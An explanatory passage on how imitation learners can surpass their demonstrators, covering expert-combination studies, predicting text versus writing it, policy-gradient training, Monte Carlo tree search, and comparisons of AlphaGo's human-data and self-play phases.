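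For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the copy can beat both only if

average of [(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the data − b's share)] > 0,

where the average is over the test questions. In other words, people must tend to write more where they know more. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better at everything and writes more about everything, the average is positive, but b's contributions still drag the copy below a.

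The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert correct knowledge of as little as 1% of the graph. The model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they had a strong enough tendency to write about what they knew. Much human writing probably shows this tendency to some degree, since lawyers write more about law than doctors do. The condition fails for subjects where misconceptions are popular and specialists rarely publish.

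Skill generalisation was much harder. The test used two-step questions, such as where a certain book's author was born, where one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew that person's birthplace. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly and also trained on 80,000 two-step examples, each within a single expert's knowledge. On questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. More varied phrasing of the individual facts raised the model's score to 37%.

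Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering. Writing out the step splits one hard question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The result shows that an imitator can have all the facts an answer needs and still fail to combine them, and that how it produces an answer can matter as much as its training data.

All of these tests used artificial experts and questions whose answers followed from facts that someone already had. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which an imitator acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

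### Working out whom to copy

An imitator can also do better by giving more weight to skilled demonstrators. Earlier, discarding a weak demonstrator required scores to identify them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, instead infer skill from the demonstrations alone, given a label for who made each one. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone follows the same good policy π with different amounts of random error:

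demonstrator's policy = ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Here ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for someone who follows π exactly. It can differ between situations. Training adjusts π and all the values of ρ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

For example, suppose one demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another with 40%, 30% and 30%. Behavioural cloning learns the average, which is 60%, 20% and 20%. ILEED can model the second demonstrator as following the first one's policy a seventh of the time and otherwise picking at random, so it can learn the better policy.

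The data from this one situation would also fit a good policy that always chooses the first action, with the two demonstrators following it 70% and 10% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that data from related situations can rule out such alternatives if the method has correctly identified which skills each situation requires.

The experiment tested the method on three small computer-game tasks in a row, using three demonstrators that were each expert at one task. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator acted well only part of the time and at random otherwise. The table shows average rewards, out of a maximum of about 1.

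| Good actions outside own speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ILEED clearly beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators had different strengths. When they acted well half the time outside their specialities, it scored 0.86 against the best demonstrator's 0.90, and it also fell short when all of them were good at everything. There was then little to gain from combining them, and ILEED still copied imperfectly. A version that could not vary its expertise estimates by situation scored only 0.19 in the first row, so most of the gain came from recognising who was good at what.

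The simulated demonstrators made exactly the random errors that ILEED assumes. Results with human data were weaker. On a task where a robot arm places a nut on a rod, ILEED averaged 66.4% success across different mixtures of operators, against 61.6% for the strongest rival imitation method. With all the operators' data together, the two tied at 78%. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players correctly by skill without their ratings, but it learned a poor policy that lost the equivalent of more than three pawns per move.

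Shared mistakes are also a problem for methods that treat deviations from a common policy as random noise. If most players make the same error, such a method may wrongly rate the minority who avoid it as weaker, unless their other choices reveal their skill.

### Asking for a better performance

If the data include ratings or results, a program can learn what people do at each level of skill or success, and a user can then ask it to perform at a high level. The program is still trained to predict what people do, but the ratings or results add information that pure imitation does not use.

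Suppose each record of the three-move position shows whether the player won. In the winning records, the player chose A 66.4% of the time, B 26.1% and C 7.6%. A copy that chooses moves in these proportions wins 53.6% of its games, barely more than the ordinary copy's 52.75%, because many of the winners played A and got lucky. Labelling records by the player's skill can help much more. If one player in twenty always plays C, a copy asked to play at that player's level will always choose C and win 80% of its games.

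This only matches the best demonstrator. To exceed them, a user would have to request a level of performance that appears nowhere in the data and hope that the program extrapolates sensibly. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that predicts actions from a requested return, as one that can outperform the best run in its training data this way. Prediction alone does not guarantee this, because the data do not determine what the program should do when given an unfamiliar request.

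Zhang and colleagues also relate their work to weak-to-strong generalisation, a term Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for cases where a large language model learns from a weaker model's answers and outperforms it. The stronger model already has knowledge from its own pretraining. It also has to copy imperfectly, because a student that reproduced every answer would reproduce every error. Neither condition holds in the averaging proof, where the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly and has nothing else to learn from.

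### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Human records can also contain patterns that the people who made them never noticed. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, suggests that a model trained on people's observations of the sky might find cycles in astronomical events and predict those events better than people can. He also argues that a model that accurately predicts human judgments must contain some of the tacit knowledge behind them, which people use but cannot state. He says he found little evidence of superhuman performance, despite many theoretical reasons to expect it.

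Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues more generally that predicting what someone will write can require more ability than writing it. He is responding to the claim that training language models such as OpenAI's GPT series on human text does not push them to develop abilities that people lack.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A reader who has seen only 10403 has to factorise it to predict the rest of the line. No one knows a practical way to do this for large enough primes.

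A predictor that can only guess evenly among the 168 primes below 1,000 has a cloning loss of 5.12 on the first factor, while one that can factorise the product has a loss of zero. A predictor can therefore keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the ability of the person who wrote the list.

Private information left the copy worse off than the demonstrator in the two-door example, but here it has the opposite effect. The writer knew the primes before writing their product. If the state is only the text so far, the recorded human "policy" factorises large numbers instantly, which no human can do, so a perfect copy of the record would be superhuman at factorising. The averaging proof is still correct, because the copy would match its demonstrators' record. But that record can score much higher than people would if they had to continue the same text without the writer's private information.

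Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists could not have known before the experiment. A writer may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

He also distinguishes predicting human errors from being prone to them. An actress who knows someone well enough to anticipate their mistakes can play the part convincingly without making those mistakes in her own life. Similarly, a program could have more chess ability than the 1000-rated players whose moves it predicts and still play their blunders when it samples at a temperature of 1, so its score as a player would understate that ability.

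### What the loss rewards and what training produces

The prime-number example shows that a better predictor would have a lower loss, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. A critic in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, agrees that human ability sets no limit on the prediction task but objects to much of the reasoning. The critic points out that people would benefit from predicting winning lottery numbers, and some try, but this reveals very little about what human minds can do.

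The critic's main objection is that a network has a fixed size and a fixed amount of training, so it will improve most where improvement takes the least capacity and training. Suppose lists of primes supply one token in a billion. Learning to factorise them perfectly would lower the average loss by about 0.000000005. Lowering the loss by 0.001 on words that make up 1% of the text would lower the average by 0.00001, about 2,000 times as much, so the network will learn the common words first.

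The same objection applies to human errors. Some errors are systematic and may be easiest to predict by reproducing the faulty reasoning behind them, which would make the predictor more like a person. Others are effectively random, and predicting them exactly would take an enormous amount of information for very little gain.

The critic also rejects Yudkowsky's statement that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. The critic argues that human brains predict too, and that predicting everything a person might sense, including the output of a particle collider, is just as unlimited a task as predicting all text. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that an actual human's abilities are not enough to solve GPT's task. Read that way, his argument refutes the claim that imitators have no use for abilities beyond those of people, but it does not show which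 of those abilities a given network will acquire.

The experiments above give a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues found that ChessFormer's internal activity grouped positions partly by which side was winning, although nobody had given the model an evaluation of any position. Knowing who is ahead helps to predict both the next moves and the recorded result, so in this case training produced an ability that the loss rewards. By contrast, the two-step examples in Abreu and colleagues' training data could be predicted by combining facts, but memorising the examples worked too, and the model became only slightly better than the shortcuts at combining facts across experts.

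A large language model trained on human text most clearly surpasses any one person in breadth of knowledge, an example of skill selection on a very large scale. It has learned from more encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and programming languages than anyone could study in a lifetime. Specialists may still be better in their own fields, but no individual covers as many.

It is less clear how much of that knowledge a model can use at once. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* lists several possibilities. A model might first infer what kind of person wrote a text, then use only the beliefs and abilities that person would have. It would then be hard to make the model superhuman with further training, because its abilities would remain divided among different imagined authors. Or it might have a single superhuman model of the world and a separate set of rules for what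 each author would know. In that case, a little further training or a well-chosen prompt might remove the restrictions.

It would be surprising if no prompt or further training could combine what a model learned from different people. But a model could easily have knowledge that no single prompt brings together. Researchers have to settle the question by experiment, and the most capable language models are poor test cases. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observes that developers now also train these models on synthetic data and human feedback, so their successes cannot be credited to predicting human text alone.

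## How reward, search and self-play improve on the teacher

An imitator can filter out its demonstrators' errors and combine their knowledge, but its data contain no evidence about moves that nobody played. A program can get that evidence by trying a move and seeing who wins, or by calculating what would follow. Google DeepMind's Go programs did both. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from its own results, and it searched ahead when it played. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by imitating its own search.

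### Policy-gradient training, step by step

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they improved AlphaGo's policy network after it had learned to predict human moves. They repeated this cycle 10,000 times:

1. The current network plays 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawing each move at random according to its probabilities.
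2. The rules of Go determine the winner, and each of the network's moves receives a return of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
3. The trainer applies the REINFORCE update, which makes the moves in won games more likely and the moves in lost games less likely.
4. The updated network starts a new batch of games. After every 500 batches, the trainer adds a copy of it to the pool of possible opponents.

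The run took 1.28 million games and one day on 50 graphics processors. The researchers picked opponents at random from the pool because a network that plays only its latest version can learn tricks that work against no other opponent.

When the researchers repeated the process, they used as the baseline a value function, which estimates the expected result from a given position. If the estimate was 0.8, a win counted as only +0.2 and a loss as −1.8, so surprising results caused the largest changes. Using this baseline made the network slightly stronger.

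### When every attempt fails

The policy gradient depends only on differences between results, so when every attempt fails, the policy has no direction in which to improve. If a failure scores 0, every update is zero. If it scores −1, each update makes the policy's latest choices less likely, but these changes cancel out on average, so the policy only drifts.

Long tasks make total failure much more likely. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence earns a reward. A random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a training run as long as AlphaGo's would contain about one success. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a chain of states like this, the gradient can shrink exponentially with the chain's length. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) similarly derives an upper bound on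 the gradient that falls towards zero as rewards become rarer. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is close to perfect or that it never reaches the states where better choices would earn more reward.

Verma reports a language-model training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The training method learned by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task, and because every attempt failed, there were no differences to learn from.

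A program can also fall into this state after a promising start, a failure that *Zero Collapse* (2026) calls "zero collapse". For example, a program that bids in auctions may learn to bid less, until one oversized update puts nearly all its bids below the winning price. It then wins nothing and spends nothing, so every return is zero and no update raises its bids again.

Demonstrations are the usual remedy. If a copy of human behaviour makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of the 20 steps, it completes the whole sequence in 12% of attempts. That is about 16 successes in a batch of 128, which is enough to compute a useful policy gradient. Because the copy only has to succeed sometimes, many systems imitate first and optimise results afterwards.

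Easier tasks can serve the same purpose as demonstrations. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) ruled out demonstrations and gave a small language model a puzzle it could not solve. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, which had ten branches of ten points each, to a named end point. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods that should have helped, two that scored intermediate steps and one that encouraged varied attempts. The step-scoring methods judged each step by completing the attempt from there several times. When none of those completions succeeded, every step looked equally bad.

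The researchers then mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points, and the model learned to solve the hard ones without any change to the algorithm. But the easier puzzles had to require the same skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When each branch had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. The experiment covered one small model and one artificial puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how often this remedy works elsewhere, but it shows that rewarding intermediate steps doesn't help if the model never reaches a solution from them.

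### Monte Carlo tree search

Policy-gradient training uses many games to change how the network plays, while search improves a single decision by examining the moves that could follow. Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate that Go offers about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. No computer can examine them all, so the program must choose which to examine.

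Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of positions, starting from the current one. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used for AlphaGo Zero, each simulation has four stages:

1. Select: from the current position, the search follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
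2. Expand: it adds the new position, and the network assigns a prior probability to each legal move there.
3. Evaluate: the same network estimates the expected result from that position, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.
4. Back up: the search returns along the path, adds one to each move's visit count, and includes the new estimate in each move's average value. It reverses the sign at every other step, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

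The original AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with a fast, weak policy and averaged the result with the network's estimate.

In the selection stage, the search picks the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT:

score of a = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is the prior probability the network gives it, N(a) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula favours moves with a high prior probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the average value matters more.

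Suppose the network gives one move a prior of 0.9 and another a prior of 0.1, but the first is worth 0.4 and the second 0.6. Let c be 1, and assume each evaluation returns the move's true value. As in AlphaGo Zero, an untried move starts with a value of 0, and the search breaks the initial tie in favour of the higher prior.

| Simulations | Visits to first move | Visits to second move | Average value |
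|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 31 | 33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 41 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 | 177 | 1,423 | 0.58 |

The last column gives the average value for a player who chooses moves in proportion to the visits. Choosing moves by the network's own probabilities would give an average of 0.42. After 100 simulations, choosing in proportion to the visits gives 0.52, and picking the most visited move gives 0.6. The search has produced a better policy without changing the network.

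The table also shows the cost of a misleading prior. A search that stopped after 30 simulations would never have tried the better move. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains both results. It proves that the visit shares closely follow the policy with the highest average value after subtracting a penalty for departing from the prior. The weight of the penalty is

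c√N / (number of moves + N),

which is 0.098 after 100 simulations and 0.025 after 1,600. The exact solution for 100 simulations gives the second move 59.3%. As *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out, every move has the same PUCT score at that solution. In the example, the two scores after 100 simulations are 0.614 and 0.617. A program that takes one small gradient step towards such a solution, instead of calculating it outright, is doing a form of policy-gradient training, so search and the policy gradient are more closely related than they look.

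Search improves a policy only if the evaluations are informative. If the network assigned the higher value to the worse of two moves, more simulations would only shift the search further toward that move. Looking ahead usually helps because later positions are easier to judge, and because some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the exact result.

### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

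AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs for each position: p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result. Its parameters start out random. Training then runs these processes in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays games against itself, 25,000 at a time, with 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. For each position s, the program stores the search's visit shares, π, and the eventual result for the player to move, z, which is +1 or −1.
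3. The trainer draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to predict π and z.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the search's visit shares, not the network's own policy, and c is a small constant (0.0001) unrelated to the constant in PUCT.

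The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2, the error is 0.64 when the player won and 1.44 when the player lost. Over many games, the prediction with the lowest error is the average result. The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by c. It discourages extreme parameter values, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games.

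The middle term, −πᵀ log p, multiplies each move's visit share by −log of the network's probability for that move, then adds up the results. In the two-move example, the visit shares are 0.41 and 0.59 and the network's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the term is

−0.41 × log 0.9 − 0.59 × log 0.1 = 1.40.

The loss is lowest, at 0.68, when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. If all the visits went to one move, it would be identical to the cloning loss. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns to choose moves by imitating its own search.

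Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. They used the same loss formula but set π to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move, and they gave the error in the predicted result much less weight. The self-taught program became the stronger player. An imitation loss therefore does not by itself limit a program to human level.

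### A teacher that keeps improving

Within one round of training, the demonstrator ceiling still applies to AlphaGo Zero's policy, which learns by copying the search. But the next round's search uses the improved network's better priors and evaluations, so the network then has a stronger player to copy.

The results of real games help correct errors in the network's estimates. Suppose the network overrates a certain type of position. The search will favour moves that lead to it, and the policy will learn to favour them too. But the program will then lose more of those games than the network predicted, and training on the (z − v)² term will lower the network's estimate of such positions. A program that learned only from its own estimates would not get this correction.

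Early resignation could weaken this check, because the program resigns based on its own estimate. The researchers therefore had it play 10% of its games to the end, and used those games to set a threshold at which fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a winnable game.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. A slow "expert", the tree search, finds good moves in particular positions, and a fast "apprentice", the network, learns to predict them and generalises to other positions. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. If the expert never improved, the method would be DAgger with a search program as the demonstrator.

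They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Their early experiments measured a single turn of the cycle:

- The network first learned to imitate a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which is about even.
- The researchers then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations would have raised its win rate to only 56%.

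The network matched its teacher, and the large improvement came from putting the network back into the search. Over further rounds, the later apprentices comfortably outperformed the early experts.

An older system for Atari games also trained a network to imitate a tree search, but the search never used the network, so the teacher stayed the same. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network remained well below the search's level even with 800,000 example moves.

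The Hex experiments also address a weakness of the cloning loss, which treats harmless and disastrous deviations alike. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, while another learned to predict the share of search visits each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

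Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Over five runs, expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. A likely reason is that REINFORCE credits every move in a game with the same result, while search compares the alternatives in each position.

The final program also beat the former champion program MoHex 1.0 in 75% of games when both used 10,000 simulations. Anthony and colleagues do not claim to have built the best Hex player, because a newer version of MoHex was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

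Both programs use forms of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between policy evaluation and policy improvement. Evaluation estimates how good each action is under the current policy, and improvement changes the policy to favour the better actions. In the three-move position, evaluation would show that C wins most often, and improvement would immediately switch the policy to C. In a longer game, the switch changes the value of earlier moves, so the program has to evaluate again.

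AlphaGo Zero evaluates its policy with the results of self-play and improves it with search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that this search can improve several moves of a plan at once, while the textbook method changes only the next action. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same cycle of evaluation and improvement to language models.

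Policy iteration never makes a policy worse if it has exact values for every state. AlphaGo Zero's neural network only approximates those values, so it has no such guarantee, and the 55% test was a precaution. A new network no better than the old one would still pass about one time in fifty by chance. The test turned out to be optional. AlphaZero, introduced by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, updates one network continuously without the test, and Anthony and colleagues did not use it either.

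### What self-play adds

A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly both sides play. In AlphaGo Zero's Go games, the compensation for moving second includes a half-point that prevents ties, so every game has a winner and a loser. These results let the program start from random moves and learn without demonstrations, whereas a random player facing a professional would lose every game and learn nothing.

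An evenly matched opponent also makes each result more informative. A game with even chances provides one bit of information, while a game that one side wins 99% of the time provides about 0.08 bits on average. As the program improves, its opponent improves with it, so the games stay close without anyone designing harder tasks.

Self-play can also produce as much data as the available computers allow. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a value function on about 29 million positions from 160,000 human games. It memorised the results of particular games, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million self-play games and trained on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network had learned to judge positions it had never encountered. The two collections were almost the same size, but positions from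 the same human game were nearly identical and shared a single result.

Self-play data also come from situations the program itself reaches. DAgger needs a demonstrator to label those situations, but in self-play the search and the rules of the game provide the labels.

A program that learns only against itself can develop blind spots. If neither side finds the right reply to a bad move, the move will keep winning. Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always counters the opponent's last strategy never settles on one. AlphaGo trained against a pool of past opponents to guard against this. Search also helps, because it considers several replies to each move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues saw no such cycling in AlphaGo Zero. They did find that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high, so they added AlphaGo's matches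 against human players to correct the scale.

### What the method requires

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers gave it the complete rules of Go. The search used them to work out which moves were legal, what position each move would lead to, and who had won. The designers had to choose the scoring rules carefully, because the usual human ones give no clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by scoring a draw as 0. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong, but each of its three games had exact rules and a definite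 result.

Each trial also has to be quick, use little computing power and do little damage if it fails. AlphaGo Zero's first training run used 4.9 million games in three days. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, that is over a trillion simulations. Played one after another at an hour each, the games would have taken more than 500 years. Generating games also used by far the most computing power in AlphaZero's training. It took 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, while 64 newer ones trained the networks. A robot that learns on real equipment cannot make nearly as many attempts, and some of its failures will break things.

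Finally, the program has to keep trying moves it currently rates as bad. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them. It also mixed random noise into the prior probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1% and the noise gave it 20%, its prior became 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 5%. The search would then probably visit the move a few times and drop it if the positions that followed were rated poorly.

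## AlphaGo's human-data phase and self-play phase compared

AlphaGo learned to choose moves first by copying human games and then by playing against itself, and its builders measured the same network after each phase. Self-play made the network clearly stronger, though only by about one amateur rank. It did more to improve AlphaGo's estimates of who was winning, and its gains were largest in AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the human phase.

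### The network that copied people

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the first policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. The players held amateur ranks of 6 to 9 dan on the server, where 9 dan is the highest. Professionals have a separate dan scale. Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the players' moves on positions held back from training. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, had reached 44.4% on a similar task. The 57.0% version was too slow for matches because it took 55 milliseconds per position, averaging its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller network that took about 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4%.

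Small improvements in predicting human moves went with large improvements in playing strength, as long as the networks played without search. Silver, Huang and colleagues compared networks of three sizes, which predicted 54.6%, 55.4% and 55.9% of moves. Against the middle-sized network, the smallest won 36% of games and the largest won 67%.

Even so, the copy played worse than the people it copied. In a tournament among Go programs, the match network had an Elo rating of 1,517 without search. Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan on KGS, had 1,298, and Crazy Stone, a commercial program ranked 6 dan, had 1,929. The copy was therefore between 2 and 4 dan, although everyone in its data was at least 6 dan. The comparison is rough, because the programs that earned those ranks may not have been the same versions that played in the tournament. A likely reason for the shortfall is that strong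 players work through possible sequences of moves before they choose, while the network had to predict their choice from the board alone.

### What self-play did for the policy

After one day of policy-gradient training through self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the copy it started from. Under the Elo formula, an 80% score corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. Silver, Huang and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one dan rank on KGS.

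The network also won 85% of its games against Pachi. It used no search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move. Accounts of AlphaGo often set this figure beside a win rate of 11% for supervised learning, which makes self-play look like an enormous improvement. But the 11% belongs to an older network, which Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained before AlphaGo existed. (All four of them later worked on AlphaGo.)

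AlphaGo's human-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi, playing a harder version than the self-play network faced, one that ran 400,000 simulations per move. Self-play therefore added at most 30 percentage points, from 55% to 85%, and probably less. The 12% win rate against another program, Fuego, which is often quoted with the 11%, is from Clark and Storkey's network. AlphaGo's human-trained network won 65% of its games against Fuego.

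The older network also shows that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to playing strength. Maddison and colleagues report that it predicted expert moves as accurately as a 6-dan human but won only 11% of its games against a program ranked 2 dan. Many moves in Go are routine, so a network can predict most of a game's moves correctly and still lose by getting a few difficult ones wrong.

Some of the self-play network's 80% score against the human-trained network may reflect greater consistency rather than new skill. The self-play network sampled its moves from its learned probabilities. Policy-gradient training concentrates those probabilities on winning moves, which removes stray errors much as sampling at a low temperature does. Repeating the match with the human-trained network at a low temperature would show how much of the improvement remains.

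Self-play also does not seem to have lifted the policy above its demonstrators. Adding 240 points to the copy's rating gives about 1,760. The 85% score against Pachi suggests a rating of at most about 1,600, because it corresponds to a lead of 300 points and the weaker version of Pachi should rate no higher than 1,298. Both estimates are below Crazy Stone's 1,929, and therefore below 6 dan. AlphaGo needed search to play at a professional level, and search worked better with the copy than with the stronger self-play policy.

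### The weaker policy guided search better

AlphaGo's search uses a policy to decide which moves to consider. Silver, Huang and colleagues tried both networks in this role and found that AlphaGo played better with the human-trained one, even though that network lost most of its games against the other. They suggest this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning trains a policy to find the single best move.

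The PUCT formula shows why variety could matter. Suppose the search favours a move worth 0.4, but the position also contains a better one. If the policy gives the better move a prior probability of 5% and the favourite the other 95%, with the constant c set to 1, the search first tries the better move after about 100 simulations. If the better move's prior is 0.5%, this takes about 6,800 simulations. Giving the second choice too low a probability does little harm when the policy plays alone, but it can keep a search from trying a good move.

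Silver, Huang and colleagues introduce their explanation with "presumably", and they did not test it. One test would be to raise the self-play policy's temperature until its move probabilities were as spread out as the human-trained policy's. If AlphaGo still played better with the human-trained policy, variety alone could not be the reason.

The result does not mean that human data are always better for guiding search. AlphaGo Zero's policy also came from self-play, but it learned from the share of search visits each move received, which preserves information about the alternatives. The original AlphaGo's policy gradient did not use this target.

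### Self-play taught AlphaGo to judge positions

The value function, by contrast, memorised the results of games when trained on human data. Training it on self-play games instead cut its error on new positions from 0.37 to 0.234.

Human data also contributed to the value function, because the human-trained policy played the first part of each self-play game used to train it. At a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play policy then finished the game. The researchers kept only the position right after the random move and the final result. The human-trained policy and the random move made the positions more varied, and the stronger self-play policy made the results more reliable.

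A value function estimates how a game will end if both sides follow a given policy, so a stronger policy gives better results to learn from. Weak players often lose from winning positions, which makes their results understate the value of those positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with a value function for the self-play policy than with one for the human-trained policy.

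The tournament also included versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, which gives a rough measure of what each part contributed. Rollouts are quick games that the search plays to the end, using a policy trained on human games from another server.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained policy, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with the policy and the self-play value function | 2,177 |
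| Search with the policy and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with the policy, rollouts and value function | 2,890 |

The version rated 2,416 had learned only by imitating people, with no training from self-play. Its search compared moves by the results of simulated games, which added about 900 points to the rating of the imitating network alone. A program can therefore go well beyond imitation by optimising results only when choosing a move.

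Adding the value function raised the rating by another 474 points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. The researchers tied their scale to the European champion Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908. By the Elo formula, the version without self-play training would win about 6% of games against him, and the complete version about 47%. A larger version, running on many machines, beat him 5–0 in a formal match in October 2015 but lost two of five informal games with shorter time limits.

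Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later trained a network to predict both moves and results from the same KGS games, and gave errors in predicting the result one-hundredth of their usual weight. This largely prevented the memorisation, and the error on new KGS positions fell to 0.185. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the training method, so the table does not show that a good value function has to come from self-play.

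Even so, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the results of professional games more accurately than the human-trained network. On games that neither had trained on, its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network was better at predicting professional results, but their table shows the reverse.

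### The same network with two sources of data

The most informative comparison in the AlphaGo papers was between that human-trained network and AlphaGo Zero. The two had the same architecture, so architecture could not explain any difference in their results. Each trained for three days.

| Measure | Human-trained network | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|
| KGS moves predicted | 60.4% | not reported |
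| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error on professional results | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. As in the three-move position, the self-taught player was worse at predicting human moves but had become much better at winning.

The self-taught network also chose the same move as a professional in nearly half of all positions, although it had never trained on a human game. The figure rose to 51.3% when a larger version trained for 40 days. Professionals and the program often agree, probably because the move is good. If getting stronger had simply meant moving away from human play, agreement should have fallen.

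The human-trained player learned from the results of human games as well as the moves, and it used the same kind of search as AlphaGo Zero, so this comparison does not set pure imitation against pure optimisation. A player that only copied human moves would have been much weaker, which makes the self-taught player's victory stronger evidence against copying alone. However, because both players used search, the experiment measured which games were better training material for a searching program and did not show what search adds to imitation.

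The two players also learned from very different amounts of data. The KGS collection contained 160,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero, at its average rate, played about ten times as many (1.6 million) in its first 24 hours. More human games might have narrowed the gap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the self-play games' quality from the effect of their quantity.

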